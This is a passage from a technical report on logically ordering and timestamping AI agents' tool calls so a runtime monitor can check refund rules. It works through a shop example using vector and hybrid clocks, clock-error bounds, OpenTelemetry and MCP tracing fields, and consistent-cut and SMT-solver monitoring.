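2. Every message carries the vector of its sending. The recipient takes the larger value for each entry, adds 1 to its own entry, and gives the result to the receipt.

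At P2, P has (0, 0, 1) and the message carries (3, 3, 0). Taking the larger value in each position gives (3, 3, 1), and adding 1 to P's own entry gives (3, 3, 2).

Event a happened before event b exactly when no entry in a's vector is larger than the matching entry in b's and at least one is smaller. If each vector has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, the events are concurrent. The approval at (1, 2, 0) therefore happened before the dispatch of the refund at (3, 3, 3). If P had dispatched the refund at P1, the monitor would compare (1, 2, 0) with (0, 0, 1) and find the two events concurrent. Ten unrelated events would change the second vector to (0, 0, 11), but the approval and the dispatch would still be concurrent.

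One vector entry is enough to tell whether an event in one process causally precedes an event in another. The approval is A's second event, and P3's vector has a 3 in A's place, so A's first three events, including the approval, are in P3's causal past.

### Hybrid logical clocks

Neither of these clocks measures time, and P's own clock is not reliable for ordering events. It reads 235 when the refund is dispatched, 15 ms earlier than the reading for the approval. A hybrid logical clock combines a clock reading and a counter in a timestamp (l, c). Here l is the latest clock reading that has reached the process, either from its own clock or in a message, and c distinguishes events with the same l.

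1. At an event of its own, the process sets l to the larger of its previous l and its clock reading. If l has not changed, it adds 1 to c. Otherwise it sets c to 0.
2. On receiving a message, it sets l to the largest of its previous l, the message's l and its clock reading. If the clock reading is larger than both of the others, it sets c to 0. Otherwise it looks at the previous timestamp and the message's timestamp, takes the larger c among those with the new l, and adds 1.

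At P2, the three candidates for l are 90, 295 and 230. The largest, 295, comes from the message, so l becomes 295 and c becomes 1. P3 gets (295, 2) because P's clock is still below 295.

A monitor compares two hybrid timestamps by l first and uses c to break ties. As with Lamport's clocks, an event that happened before another always has the smaller timestamp, but a smaller timestamp does not prove that its event happened first. For example, P1 at (90, 0) has a smaller timestamp than the approval at (250, 0), but the two events are concurrent.

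Unlike Lamport clocks, hybrid clocks can sometimes show which of two events came first in real time, even if no message connects them. If the values of l differ by more than the skew bound, the event with the smaller l came first. Two clocks with an error of up to 100 ms each can differ by up to 200 ms, so the 160 ms between P1 and the approval is too short to establish which came first, but 210 ms would have been enough.

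For rules about elapsed time, such as R2, the monitor also needs the plain clock reading. P3's l is 60 ms ahead of P's own clock because of another machine's clock.

### The cost of a clock, and tools that drop it

With 8-byte integers, a Lamport clock adds 8 bytes to each message. A hybrid timestamp also fits into 8 bytes, with 48 bits for milliseconds and 16 for the counter. A vector needs 8 bytes for every process, which is 24 bytes for S, A and P, or 32 with the payment service. With 1,000 sub-agents and server instances, the vector would take 8,000 bytes. If processes come and go, each entry also needs the name of its process.

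A design with less overhead records only the identifier of each message, and the monitor computes the vectors later. The overhead per message stays the same however many processes there are, but the monitor needs every record along the chain. If the record of S3 is missing, the monitor cannot connect S2 to P2. When the records include vectors, the monitor can compare the approval and the refund directly.

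If a third-party tool ignores the clocks but only answers the host, the monitor loses little information about event order. Suppose the approval service returns no timestamp. The approval still took effect between S1 and S2, so it came before S3 and before everything P did after receiving the message. The monitor loses only the approval's exact position between S1 and S2.

The loss is greater when agents communicate through the tool. Suppose S writes the approval into a ticket system, P reads the ticket at P2 instead of receiving a message, and the ticket system does not pass the vector on. The dispatch of the refund then has the vector (0, 0, 3) and looks concurrent with the approval at (1, 2, 0), although it came later. Any order the vectors show is still correct, but apparent concurrency may mean only that nobody recorded the connection. Lamport numbers fare worse, because the dispatch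 and the approval both have the number 3, and by Lamport's guarantee this would rule out that the approval came first.

The agents can avoid the problem by including evidence of which event came first in the data they pass between calls. The Model Context Protocol advises servers that need state across calls to create an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Similarly, the approval service could return a random approval number, and the payment service could require that number for the refund. If nobody can guess the number, and the service creates it only when it approves the order, a refund that contains it must come after the approval, however the ticket system handles timestamps.

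### What current conventions carry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the records programs produce about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation by its start and end times, an identifier and the identifier of a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for language models and agents, including identifiers for the tool call, the agent, the conversation and the model's response. The response identifier could mark the turn if the host also copies it into the tool calls' records. The list has no sequence number or logical clock.

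These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing software should keep producing the older version by default, so a monitor that combines logs from several frameworks may receive different names for the same field.

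Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* gives an example of a tool call in the Model Context Protocol. The request contains an id, the method, the tool's name and arguments, and information about the client and the protocol version. The id is 1, and another host could be using the same number at the same time. The July revision of the protocol removed the session identifier that might have distinguished the two requests.

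The Model Context Protocol reserves three optional fields for tracing, described in a proposal with final status. One, traceparent, contains the identifier of the host's span, so a server can record its own span as a child of the host's. The other two, tracestate and baggage, hold additional values, and a host could use baggage to send a logical timestamp. The server would also have to return its own timestamp with the result, but the three fields define no way to do this.

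| Field | OpenTelemetry for generative AI | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Tool call id | Request id, new for each attempt |
| Dispatch and return | Start and end of a span | Request and result, without times |
| Sequence number | None | None |
| Turn or parent step | Response id, parent span | Parent span, if the host sends it |
| Link from sending to receipt | Parent span, if both sides support it | Request id, and optionally the parent span |
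| Logical clock | None | None |

An optional field helps only if the software at both ends uses it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's Ruby library leaves the three fields intact but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, so the server's developer has to connect them to a tracing system. A Go package on pkg.go.dev (2026) makes this connection and joins client and server requests into one tree of spans.

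A parent-child link between spans shows that the parent started before the child, but not the order in which siblings ran. If the payments agent's turn is the parent of three spans for the refunds of orders 19 to 21, the tree looks the same whether the host ran the refunds one after another or all at once. Start and end times can show that one sibling ended before the next began, provided that both times come from the same clock and nobody reset it in between. If the times overlap, the effects could have occurred in either order.

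Tracing software usually exports a span when the operation ends, so a monitor that reads exported spans receives the record of a dispatch only after the call has returned. Many installations also keep only a sample of the spans to save storage. If the span that records an approval is discarded, a monitor could wrongly treat the approval as never given.

### Agentao as a worked design

*Agentao* shows how a single host can produce most of the missing fields. Each event has a kind, a session, a turn, a time and other content. The design requires a start event between the permission event and the closing event of every call that runs. Denied and cancelled calls get a permission event and a closing event with the status "cancelled", so that readers don't mistake them for successful calls. The runtime can also store its events in an append-only file, where an event's position can serve as its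 sequence number.

This rule orders the events within one call but not events from different calls. In the published pseudocode, the runtime decides on all the calls in a turn, runs the permitted ones, and adds their start and closing events to the trace only after they have all finished. If an implementation did exactly this, positions in the trace would not show which of two parallel calls ended first. The paper's text says the closing event comes when the call ends, which is the behavior a monitor needs.

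If a rule calls for human confirmation, the pseudocode records the permission event before it asks the person, so the event contains neither the answer nor the time of the answer. A later start event shows that the person said yes, because the runtime starts such a call only after a confirmation. To check R2 against a human approval, a developer would have to add an event for the answer.

Agentao runs calls to the same tool instance one at a time to protect the output and callbacks they share, which also establishes their order. If the payments agent issues the refunds for orders 19 to 21 through one instance, each call finishes before the next starts, and the log shows which refund came third. The logged order is sure to match the order in which the money moved only if the payment service moves the money before it replies. Serialization also applies only within one runtime, so a second agent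 with its own runtime could send refunds to the same service at the same time.

Cancelled calls weaken the inference. Agentao passes a cancellation on only to tools that support it, so a cancelled refund could still take effect after its closing event. The transport specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) defines a cancel message for stdio, the transport for servers that run as local programs, but not for HTTP, which remote tools use. A monitor should therefore treat the outcome of a cancelled refund as unknown.

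The paper describes a design and three example applications. It includes no measurements, so the overhead of recording all these events in a busy system is unknown.

### A minimal record for order 17

The following record continues the exchange between S, A and P, and adds the payment service, B. Each event is labelled with the letter of its source, followed by its sequence number.

| Event | Kind and status | Call | Turn | Cause | Clock |
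|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Dispatch of approve(17) | c1 | s4 | | 12:00:00.205 |
| A2 | Effect of approve(17) | c1 | | S1 | 12:00:00.250 |
| S2 | Return of approve(17), complete | c1 | s4 | | 12:00:00.290 |
| S3 | Message to P about the approval | | s5 | | 12:00:00.295 |
| P2 | Receipt of the message | | | S3 | 12:00:00.230 |
| P3 | Dispatch of refund(17) | c2 | p3 | | 12:00:00.235 |
| B1 | Effect of refund(17) | c2 | | P3 | 12:00:00.400 |
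| P4 | Return of refund(17), complete | c2 | p3 | | 12:00:00.340 |

Each field supports a different inference:

| Field | What the monitor can infer |
|---|---|
| Source and number | S2 came before S3, and P2 before P3, even though P's clock is slow. |
| Kind and status | The approval took effect before S2, and the refund took effect between P3 and P4. |
| Call | A2 and S2 belong to the dispatch at S1, and B1 and P4 to the dispatch at P3. A retry would have the same call identifier. |
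| Turn | The support agent's model had the result of the approval before it wrote the message to P. |
| Cause | S3 came before P2. |
| Clock, with its error of 100 ms | The approval was at most 350 ms old when the refund took effect. |

The approval came before S2, S2 before S3, S3 before P2, P2 before P3, and P3 before the refund took effect. "Satisfied" is therefore a sound verdict on R1, although the timestamps of the two effects could not establish it. The verdict would be equally sound without the two services' records, because the hosts' records contain the whole chain. Checking R2 also requires the clock readings, and 350 ms is far below its limit of 60 seconds.

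If P's host had not recorded S3 as the cause of P2, nothing would connect the two agents' records. The monitor would again have only the services' timestamps, and its verdict on both rules would be "inconclusive".

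## Bounding the clock error between tools and services

If no recorded message links an approval to its refund, a monitor may have only clock readings to determine which came first. It can use them only if it has a bound on each clock's error. This report has so far assumed a bound of plus or minus 100 ms for the shop's clocks. A real system has to derive its bound from how fast its clocks drift and how well its machines correct them.

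### Offset, drift, steps and resolution

A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and the true time. In the record for order 17, the clock on P, the payments agent's host, was 90 ms slow, so its offset was −90 ms. Drift is the rate at which the offset changes. A clock that gains 50 microseconds every second gains 180 ms in an hour. Synchronisation software compares the clock with a more accurate one and corrects the offset either gradually, by running the clock slightly faster or slower, or all at once, which is called a step.

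Limited timestamp resolution adds further error. If the approval service truncates its timestamps to whole seconds and its clock is off by up to 100 ms in either direction, an approval stamped 12:00:00 could have happened at any time from 11:59:59.900 to just before 12:00:01.100.

A clock step during a call makes the call's measured duration wrong. Suppose a host dispatches a call when its clock reads 12:00:00.330, the synchronisation software then sets the clock back by 200 ms, and the result arrives 50 ms after the dispatch. The clock now reads 12:00:00.180, so the call appears to have ended 150 ms before it began. Operating systems also offer a monotonic clock, which counts up from an arbitrary starting point and never goes back, so it would give the correct duration of 50 ms.

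Monotonic readings from different machines can't be compared, so a host should record the time of day for comparison with other machines and the monotonic reading for durations. The monotonic clock can still drift, but at 50 microseconds per second it drifts only 3 ms over the 60 seconds of R2.

Monitoring methods for imprecise clocks often assume that clocks never step backward. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) requires every local clock to strictly increase, and *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) requires that no clock decreases. Time-of-day timestamps violate both conditions if the machine steps its clock back.

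### Measuring an offset over a network

The Network Time Protocol (NTP) estimates the offset between a client and a time server from a single exchange of messages. The client sends a request at T1 on its own clock. The server receives it at T2 and replies at T3, both on the server's clock, and the client receives the reply at T4 on its own clock. Let θ be the amount by which the server's clock is ahead of the client's, and let d1 and d2 be the travel times of the request and the reply. Then:

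```
T2 − T1 = θ + d1
T3 − T4 = θ − d2
```

NTP estimates θ as half the sum of the two lines, which is θ + (d1 − d2)/2. The error is therefore (d1 − d2)/2, which is zero if both messages take equally long. The client cannot measure d1 or d2 separately, but it can calculate their sum, the round-trip delay, as (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2). Because neither travel time can be negative, the error is at most half the round-trip delay in either direction.

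Suppose P queries a perfect time server while its own clock is 90 ms slow. The request takes 30 ms to arrive, the server replies 2 ms later, and the reply takes 10 ms to return. The four timestamps, in milliseconds, are T1 = 100, T2 = 220, T3 = 222 and T4 = 142. The estimated offset is (120 + 80)/2 = 100 ms, and the round-trip delay is 42 − 2 = 40 ms. P can conclude that the server is between 80 and 120 ms ahead, which includes the true offset of 90 ms. The same four timestamps would result if the request had taken the whole 40 ms and the true offset were 80 ms, so P cannot narrow this range from this exchange alone.

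The limit holds only at the moment of the exchange. Afterwards, P has to add its clock's drift and any error in the server's own clock. With a drift of up to 50 microseconds per second, P's limit grows from 20 ms to 70 ms in 1,000 seconds. It is therefore reasonable to assume an error of ±100 ms for a machine that queries a distant server every 15 minutes.

Much smaller errors are possible. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, cite a 1995 result that NTP can keep clocks on a local network within one millisecond of each other. With clocks that close, the 150 ms between the stamps of order 17 would be more than enough to tell which event came first. But the shop's approval and payment services may belong to different companies in different places, in which case the local-network figure would not apply.

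A single limit for all events must also cover the worst moment, such as the end of a long period without synchronisation. TrueTime, the clock service Google built for its Spanner database, avoids this by returning an interval from the earliest to the latest time it could be, so each timestamp has its own error bound. If the approval service's clock had reported an error of up to 20 ms for order 17 and the payment service's clock up to 30 ms, the approval would have happened by 12:00:00.270 at the latest and the refund at 12:00:00.370 at the earliest, so "satisfied" would be a sound verdict on R1.

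### When two timestamps settle the order

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let event a have timestamp t(a) from a clock with an error of up to e(a), and likewise for event b. The true time of a is at most t(a) + e(a), and the true time of b is at least t(b) − e(b). So a certainly came first if:

```
t(b) − t(a) > e(a) + e(b)
```

If the gap between the timestamps is smaller than the sum of their error limits, b could have happened first. If the gap equals the sum, the two events could have happened at the same instant.

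A bound on clock error is needed only to order events from different sources, because sequence numbers already order events from the same source. Henry and colleagues, for example, let a monitor swap two events only if they come from different components and their timestamps differ by at most 2ε, where ε is the error of one clock against a reference clock.

The factor of two is easy to miss because ε stands for two different quantities in the literature: the error of a single clock and the largest difference between any two clocks. Ganguly and colleagues use the second, so a gap of more than one ε is enough to order two events. For the shop, that ε is 200 ms. If a developer entered the 100 ms error of a single clock instead, the monitor would return "satisfied" for order 17, whose gap is 150 ms. This verdict would be unsound because the gap is less than 200 ms.

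The true time between a and b can differ from the stamped gap by up to e(a) + e(b) in either direction. If each order has one approval and one refund, and both records have arrived, the shop's rules give these verdicts:

| Refund's stamp minus approval's stamp | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.2 s | violated | violated |
| −0.2 s to 0.2 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Above 0.2 s, up to 59.8 s | satisfied | satisfied |
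| Above 59.8 s, up to 60.2 s | satisfied | inconclusive |
| Above 60.2 s | satisfied | violated |

Order 17's gap of 0.15 s falls in the second row of the table, and order 18's gap of 59.9 s in the fourth.

Basin and colleagues argue that existing clocks are accurate enough for many applications, such as checking deadlines of seconds or even milliseconds. This is convincing for R2's upper limit, because only gaps within 0.2 s of the limit are in doubt. If the gaps were spread evenly over a minute, fewer than one refund in a hundred would fall in that range. The argument is weaker for R1. An agent that issues a refund as soon as it learns of the approval will often do so within 0.2 s, so the doubtful range may contain a large share of its refunds.

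A monitor that ignores clock error and sorts events by timestamp can be wrong in both directions. Two more orders show this, with every clock within its limit of 100 ms:

| | Order 23 | Order 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, true time | 12:05:00.000 | 12:06:00.100 |
| Approval, timestamp | 12:05:00.080 | 12:06:00.030 |
| Refund, true time | 12:05:00.100 | 12:06:00.000 |
| Refund, timestamp | 12:05:00.020 | 12:06:00.070 |
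| R1 after sorting by timestamp | violated | satisfied |
| R1 in fact | satisfied | violated |

The monitor raises a false alarm for order 23. For order 24, it misses a refund that went out before anyone approved it. Under the ordering rule, both cases are inconclusive because the timestamps are only 60 ms and 40 ms apart.

### Using the host's own clock

The host can often determine the order of events without the services' clocks. Suppose one host runs both of the shop's agents. By its own clock, it received the result of approve(17) at 12:00:00.310 and dispatched refund(17) at 12:00:00.330. The approval returned before the refund was dispatched, so it must have taken effect first, and R1 holds whatever the services' timestamps show. Even an hour's error in the host's clock would not matter, because the host's sequence numbers show the same order.

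With durations from the monotonic clock, the host can also check R2. The approval's age at the time of the refund is at least the time from the approval's return to the refund's dispatch, and at most the time from the approval's dispatch to the refund's return. Suppose the host recorded these readings for order 18, in seconds:

| Call | Dispatch | Return |
|---|---|---|
| approve(18) | 0.000 | 0.080 |
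| refund(18) | 59.890 | 59.980 |

The age is then between 59.810 and 59.980 s. Even with 3 ms of drift it stays below 60 s, so a verdict of "satisfied" would be sound, although the services' timestamps could not establish it. The method works best with fast calls. If the refund had taken two seconds to return, the upper limit would be 61.890 s, and the limit of 60.1 s from the services' timestamps would be tighter. A monitor can calculate both ranges and use their overlap.

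These inferences assume that each effect falls between the call's dispatch and its return. A tool that starts a background job breaks the assumption, because it returns a message such as "accepted" and does the work later. The consequences depend on which call it is:

- If the approval runs in the background, its return no longer proves that anybody has approved the order, and the argument for R1 fails.
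- If only the refund runs in the background, the argument for R1 still works, because the refund cannot take effect before its dispatch. But R2 loses its upper limit. A refund dispatched 59 seconds after the approval may move the money at 62 seconds.

The host can restore a limit on when a background job took effect by querying the service for the job's status. If one query returns "pending" and a later one returns "done", the effect came after the host sent the first query and before the second returned. A call whose reply never arrives has the same problem as a background job, since the host can record when it started but not when, or whether, it took effect.

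### Monitoring with imprecise timestamps

Developers can sometimes account for clock error without a new monitor. *On Real-Time Monitoring* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2014) identifies classes of formulas in a metric temporal logic for which existing monitors, designed for precise timestamps, can still correctly check a system with imprecise clocks.

The 2019 article by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu includes an example of how to adapt a formula. The original rule requires an acknowledgement within 100 ms of a request, and the two clocks differ by less than 1 ms. The adapted rule is:

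```
ALWAYS req IMPLIES ONCE[0 ms, 1 ms) EVENTUALLY[0 ms, 101 ms) ack
```

EVENTUALLY checks later entries in the log, just as ONCE checks earlier ones. The formula goes back by up to 1 ms, in case the acknowledgement has the earlier timestamp, and then allows 101 ms instead of 100. This prevents false alarms, but the rule now accepts some acknowledgements that were actually late.

For R2, the same idea leads to a pair of formulas, one looser than the rule and one stricter:

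```
Loose:   ALWAYS FORALL o. refund(o) IMPLIES
           (ONCE[0 s, 60.2 s] approve(o) OR EVENTUALLY[0 s, 0.2 s] approve(o))
Strict:  ALWAYS FORALL o. refund(o) IMPLIES ONCE(0.2 s, 59.8 s] approve(o)
```

If a refund fails the loose formula, no clock error within the limits could make it compliant, so the verdict "violated" is sound. If it passes the strict formula, "satisfied" is sound. If it passes only the loose formula, the verdict is "inconclusive", as with order 18, where 59.9 lies between 59.8 and 60.2. An ordinary monitor can evaluate both formulas, but it has to wait 0.2 s after a refund in case a matching approval has a later timestamp.

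The pair can return "inconclusive" even when the evidence is sufficient. Suppose an order has two approvals, stamped 60.0 s and 0.1 s before the refund. Neither is conclusive alone, because the older one may have expired and the newer one may have come after the refund. But the same two clocks produced all the stamps, so if their offsets did not change during that minute, both true ages differ from the stamped ages by the same amount. If the true ages are longer than the stamped ones, the newer approval came before the refund. If they are shorter or equal, the older approval was at most 60 seconds old. At least one approval is therefore valid in either case, and "satisfied" would be sound.

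To find this answer, a monitor has to apply one consistent set of clock corrections to the whole trace. Koll and Abbas call such a set a retiming, which maps every local clock to a common reference time without moving any reading by more than ε. The engineer writes the rule as if all tools and services shared one clock, so they don't have to decide whether the approval service or the payment service measures the 60 seconds. Koll and Abbas define a run as satisfying a rule if the rule holds under at least one retiming. In the terms used here, this only means that the rule may have held, and a sound "satisfied" would require it to hold under every retiming.

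Conditions are difficult to combine in this approach because each may hold under a different retiming. One retiming may put the approval of order 17 before the refund and another may put it after, but no single retiming does both. A monitor that checked the two conditions separately would find each possible and wrongly conclude that both could hold together. Koll and Abbas restrict which conditions a rule may join with "and" so that they don't have to keep track of all the retimings.

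Besides clock error, the way events are recorded can also obscure their order. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues studied a proposed data recorder for medical devices, similar to an aircraft's black box. The recorder saves data once per period, called a frame. It preserves the sequence of values for each variable, but not the order of changes across variables. If x changes once and y three times in a frame, four orders are possible.

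Their monitor works through the trace one frame at a time, evaluating every part of the formula under every possible order. It marks a part true if it is true in all the orders, false if it is false in all of them, and "uncertain" otherwise. It then uses these values to evaluate the next frame.

Wang, Ayoub and colleagues tested this with 625 formulas, generated from 25 common templates, on 40 random traces of 20 frames each. Of the 25,000 combinations of formula and trace, 15.61% ended with an uncertain verdict. The verdict was uncertain at some point in 7,129 combinations, and in 51.34% of these it stayed uncertain until the end. These rates come from random data, so they do not predict how often a monitor of real agents would be uncertain.

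The method can also miss a definite answer, although the definite verdicts it does give are sound. Suppose φ and ψ are both uncertain, and φ is true in exactly those orders where ψ is false. Then "φ or ψ" is true in every order, but the monitor still rates it as uncertain.

A service that sends its logs in batches, or truncates its timestamps to whole seconds, creates frames of this kind. But the method assumes that frames have a known order, which holds for a single recorder but not near frame boundaries when two services have separate clocks. The method also has no operators for elapsed time, so it could check R1 but not R2.

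### When the assumed bound is wrong

All these methods depend on the limit configured for the clock error. *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when that limit does not match the system. The paper's monitor looks for moments when a condition could have been true in every process at once, such as the same account being logged in at several terminals. It reports a combination of local states, one from each process, if no message rules out that they occurred together and their timestamps differ by no more than the configured limit.

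Precision is the share of reported combinations that are possible under the actual bound, and recall is the share of possible combinations that the monitor reports. For n processes, a probability β that the condition becomes true in a process at each time step, and a duration of ℓ steps for which it stays true, the study derives:

```
f(x)      = (1 − (1 − β)^(x + ℓ − 1))^(n − 1)
precision = f(min(actual, assumed)) / f(assumed)
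recall    = f(min(actual, assumed)) / f(actual)
```

With five processes, steps of 1 ms, β = 1%, ℓ = 1 and an actual bound of 200 ms, the formulas give:

| Assumed bound | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100% | 29% |
| 200 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 400 ms | 60% | 100% |
| None (messages only) | 56% | 100% |

The monitor misses combinations if the bound is too small and reports impossible ones if it is too large. The simulations agree with the formulas. Without any bound, 43.71% of the simulated reports were false with five processes, and 93.51% were false with 20.

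The effect of a small mistake in the assumed bound depends on the system. With 50 processes and a condition that becomes true about once a second in each, a monitor that uses only messages is mostly wrong if the actual bound is under about 3.6 seconds and mostly right if it is over about 5.6 seconds. Its precision changes quickly between these values. When the actual bound is small, a monitor can achieve both high precision and high recall only if its assumed bound is almost exactly right.

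The study covers conditions that hold at the same time, not rules about order or elapsed time, so its percentages do not apply to R1 and R2. Underestimating the clock error also affects a monitor with three verdicts differently from overestimating it. If the shop assumed an error of 60 ms per clock when the real limit is 100 ms, the monitor would treat any gap above 120 ms as proof and give an unsound "satisfied" for order 17. If the shop assumed 500 ms, the monitor would return "inconclusive" more often, but its definite verdicts would remain sound. A developer who is unsure of the real limit should therefore choose the larger bound.

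The dispatch and return times of a tool call can sometimes show that an assumed bound on clock error is too small. In the earlier record of order 17, P dispatched the refund at 12:00:00.235 and received the result at 12:00:00.340, and the payment service stamped the effect with 12:00:00.400. If the effect fell between dispatch and return, the payment service's clock was between 60 and 165 ms ahead of P's. This is consistent with a bound of 100 ms on each clock's error, which allows the clocks to differ by up to 200 ms. If the stamp had been 12:00:00.600, the difference would have been at least 260 ms, and at least one clock would have exceeded its bound. The monitor could not identify which one, but it could avoid basing a verdict on those timestamps.

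## Checking a rule against every possible order

Once a monitor has a bound on the difference between clocks, it can determine which pairs of events have a known order. If all the records have arrived, it can then find the verdict on a rule in three steps:

1. List the compatible orders, using happened-before and the skew bound.
2. Evaluate the rule on each of them.
3. Return "satisfied" if the rule holds in all of them, "violated" if it holds in none, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

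### Four events, four orders

Orders 23 and 24, whose timestamps misled a monitor that sorted by them, make a small example. The skew bound is 200 ms.

| Event | Source | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| refund(23) | Payment service | 12:05:00.020 |
| approve(23) | Approval service | 12:05:00.080 |
| approve(24) | Approval service | 12:06:00.030 |
| refund(24) | Payment service | 12:06:00.070 |

Both events of order 23 came before both events of order 24, because their timestamps are almost a minute apart, but the order within each pair is unknown. That leaves four compatible orders:

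| Compatible order | R1 for order 23 | R1 for order 24 | R1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(23), refund(23), approve(24), refund(24) | holds | holds | satisfied |
| refund(23), approve(23), approve(24), refund(24) | fails | holds | violated |
| approve(23), refund(23), refund(24), approve(24) | holds | fails | violated |
| refund(23), approve(23), refund(24), approve(24) | fails | fails | violated |

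The verdict on R1 is "inconclusive". The procedure gives no reason to treat the four orders as equally likely, so the verdict doesn't imply a one-in-four probability that the shop complied.

Other rules get definite verdicts on the same four events. R3 allows up to two refunds in ten seconds, and these two are a minute apart in every compatible order, so R3 is satisfied. A rule that allowed only one refund in two minutes would be violated in all four orders.

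Checking a rule against whole event orders can also settle it when checking each pair of events separately cannot. Suppose two agents may both approve and refund. One refunds order 25, waits for the result, and then approves order 26. The other refunds order 26, waits for the result, and then approves order 25. If all this happens within 200 ms and the agents exchange no messages, nobody can tell whether order 25 was approved before it was refunded, and the same is true of order 26. But all six possible event orders begin with a refund, before anything has been approved. Each one violates R1, so "violated" is a sound verdict even though the monitor cannot identify which refund was premature.

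For rules about elapsed time, the monitor must consider both the possible sequences of events and the different times at which each event could have occurred, as with the 59.9 seconds of order 18.

### Counting states instead of orders

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical. If three agents each perform four events within the skew bound and exchange no messages, there are 12! / (4! × 4! × 4!), or 34,650, compatible orders. A fifth event for each agent would raise the number to 756,756.

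Many of these orderings pass through the same intermediate states. A consistent cut, also called a consistent global state, is a set of events that includes everything that happened before any of its members. It describes a moment when exactly those events had occurred. With three independent agents, a cut depends only on how many events each agent has completed, from zero to four, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cuts. The events of orders 23 and 24 have seven cuts. A set containing only approve(24) is not a consistent cut, because both events of order 23 happened before approve(24).

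Each compatible order is a path that starts at the empty cut and adds one event at a time until the cut contains every event. Researchers call a condition *possibly* true if at least one path passes through a cut where the condition holds. They call it *definitely* true if every path does, even if different paths do so at different cuts.

The condition to check is that a refund has gone out for an order that nobody has yet approved. For orders 23 and 24, it is possibly true because some paths begin with refund(23), but it is not definitely true. For orders 25 and 26, it is definitely true because every path begins with one of the two refunds. R1 is satisfied if the condition is not possibly true, violated if it is definitely true, and inconclusive if it is possibly but not definitely true.

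Some rules depend on the path to a cut as well as the cut itself. For example, if a cut contains one approval and one revocation of unknown order, the permission "(NOT revoke) SINCE approve" is in force if and only if the approval came last. A monitor can turn such a rule into a finite automaton and store, for each cut, all the states that the automaton could be in. It starts from the empty cut. For every event that could come next, it moves the automaton from each stored state and adds the new state to the larger cut's set. The states stored for the full cut are exactly those that the compatible orders can produce. With 125 cuts and three automaton states, the monitor stores at most 375 combinations instead of running through 34,650 sequences.

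The number of cuts still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten independent agents with four events each have 9,765,625 cuts. Clocks can reduce this number when events are sparse. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) cites Stoller's result that, when the events in each process are further apart than the skew bound, the number of global states is at most proportional to the number of processes times the number of events in each.

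### Easy and hard conditions

A better algorithm probably cannot remove this growth for every condition, because deciding whether an arbitrary Boolean condition is possibly true is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would give fast methods for thousands of others for which nobody has found one. Tekken Valapil and colleagues show that an earlier proof of NP-completeness for systems without clocks also works under a skew bound. Therefore, unless P = NP, no monitor can be accurate, run in polynomial time and leave the system undisturbed for all conditions. Their proof requires every process to have a relevant event within one period of length ε, which may be rare in practice.

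Conjunctive conditions are much easier to check. They use "and" to join statements about single processes, such as "agent 1 has a refund open for order 17 and agent 2 has a refund open for order 17". The monitor starts with the first period in each process during which its statement was true. If one of these periods certainly ended before another began, it can't be part of a solution, so the monitor replaces it with the next such period from the same process. It stops when all the periods could have overlapped or when one process has none left. Each step discards a period, so the work grows only polynomially.

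R1 is also easy to check. To find out whether some compatible order violates it, the monitor checks each refund's causal past. If that past contains no approval of the same order, the refund could have come before any approval. To find out whether some compatible order satisfies R1, the monitor tries to build one. At each step it adds any event whose predecessors it has already placed, except a refund that still lacks an approval. If only such refunds are available, no compatible order satisfies R1. The monitor never has to backtrack, because adding one event cannot block another. For orders 25 and 26, only such refunds are available at the first step, so the verdict is "violated".

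A shop that only had to check R1 would therefore not need advanced tools. These tools become useful when a rule combines the states of many agents, nests several temporal operators, or limits elapsed time.

### Leaving the search to a solver

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. It either returns such values or proves that none exist. Tekken Valapil and colleagues use the solver Z3 to search for a bad global state without listing the cuts. Their monitor gives every process a variable for its clock reading at the moment in question and another for its state. It then adds four types of constraint:

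- The clock readings of any two processes differ by at most ε.
- If the recipient's reading is at or after the receipt of a message, the sender's reading is after its sending.
- Each process has the state that it reported for its clock reading.
- The forbidden condition is true.

In their example, two processes take turns using a shared resource. Process 1 uses it from 45 to 50 on its own clock, and process 2 uses it from 55 to 60 on its own clock. If the clocks can differ by more than 5, the solver finds a moment when both could have been using it. Now suppose process 1 sends a message at 51 and process 2 receives it at 54. Process 1 finished with the resource before sending the message, and process 2 started using it after receiving the message, so the constraints have no solution, however large ε is.

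The team simulated ten processes whose clocks differed by up to 10 ms, with an average of 1,000 messages per second, each taking 1 ms. Z3 checked one second of activity at a time. One workload changed the processes' states at random, and the monitor looked for moments when all ten, exactly five or at least five were "true". In another, each process had a 100 ms slot for a shared resource and was supposed to stop 10 ms before the end, but had a 10% chance of continuing for an extra millisecond.

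Checking took less time when the processes sent fewer messages or changed state less often, and the faulty time-slot program was easier to check than the random workload. Raising the message delay from 0.1 to 100 ms added at most half a second. For some conditions, checking time first rose with the skew bound ε and then fell. Tekken Valapil and colleagues suspect this is because a larger ε means fewer periods to examine but more events in each.

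Whether such a monitor can keep up depends on how long the solver takes. If the solver needs three seconds to check each second of activity, three machines working in rotation can keep pace, but each result arrives about three seconds late. That delay is acceptable for an alarm but not for deciding whether to allow a refund.

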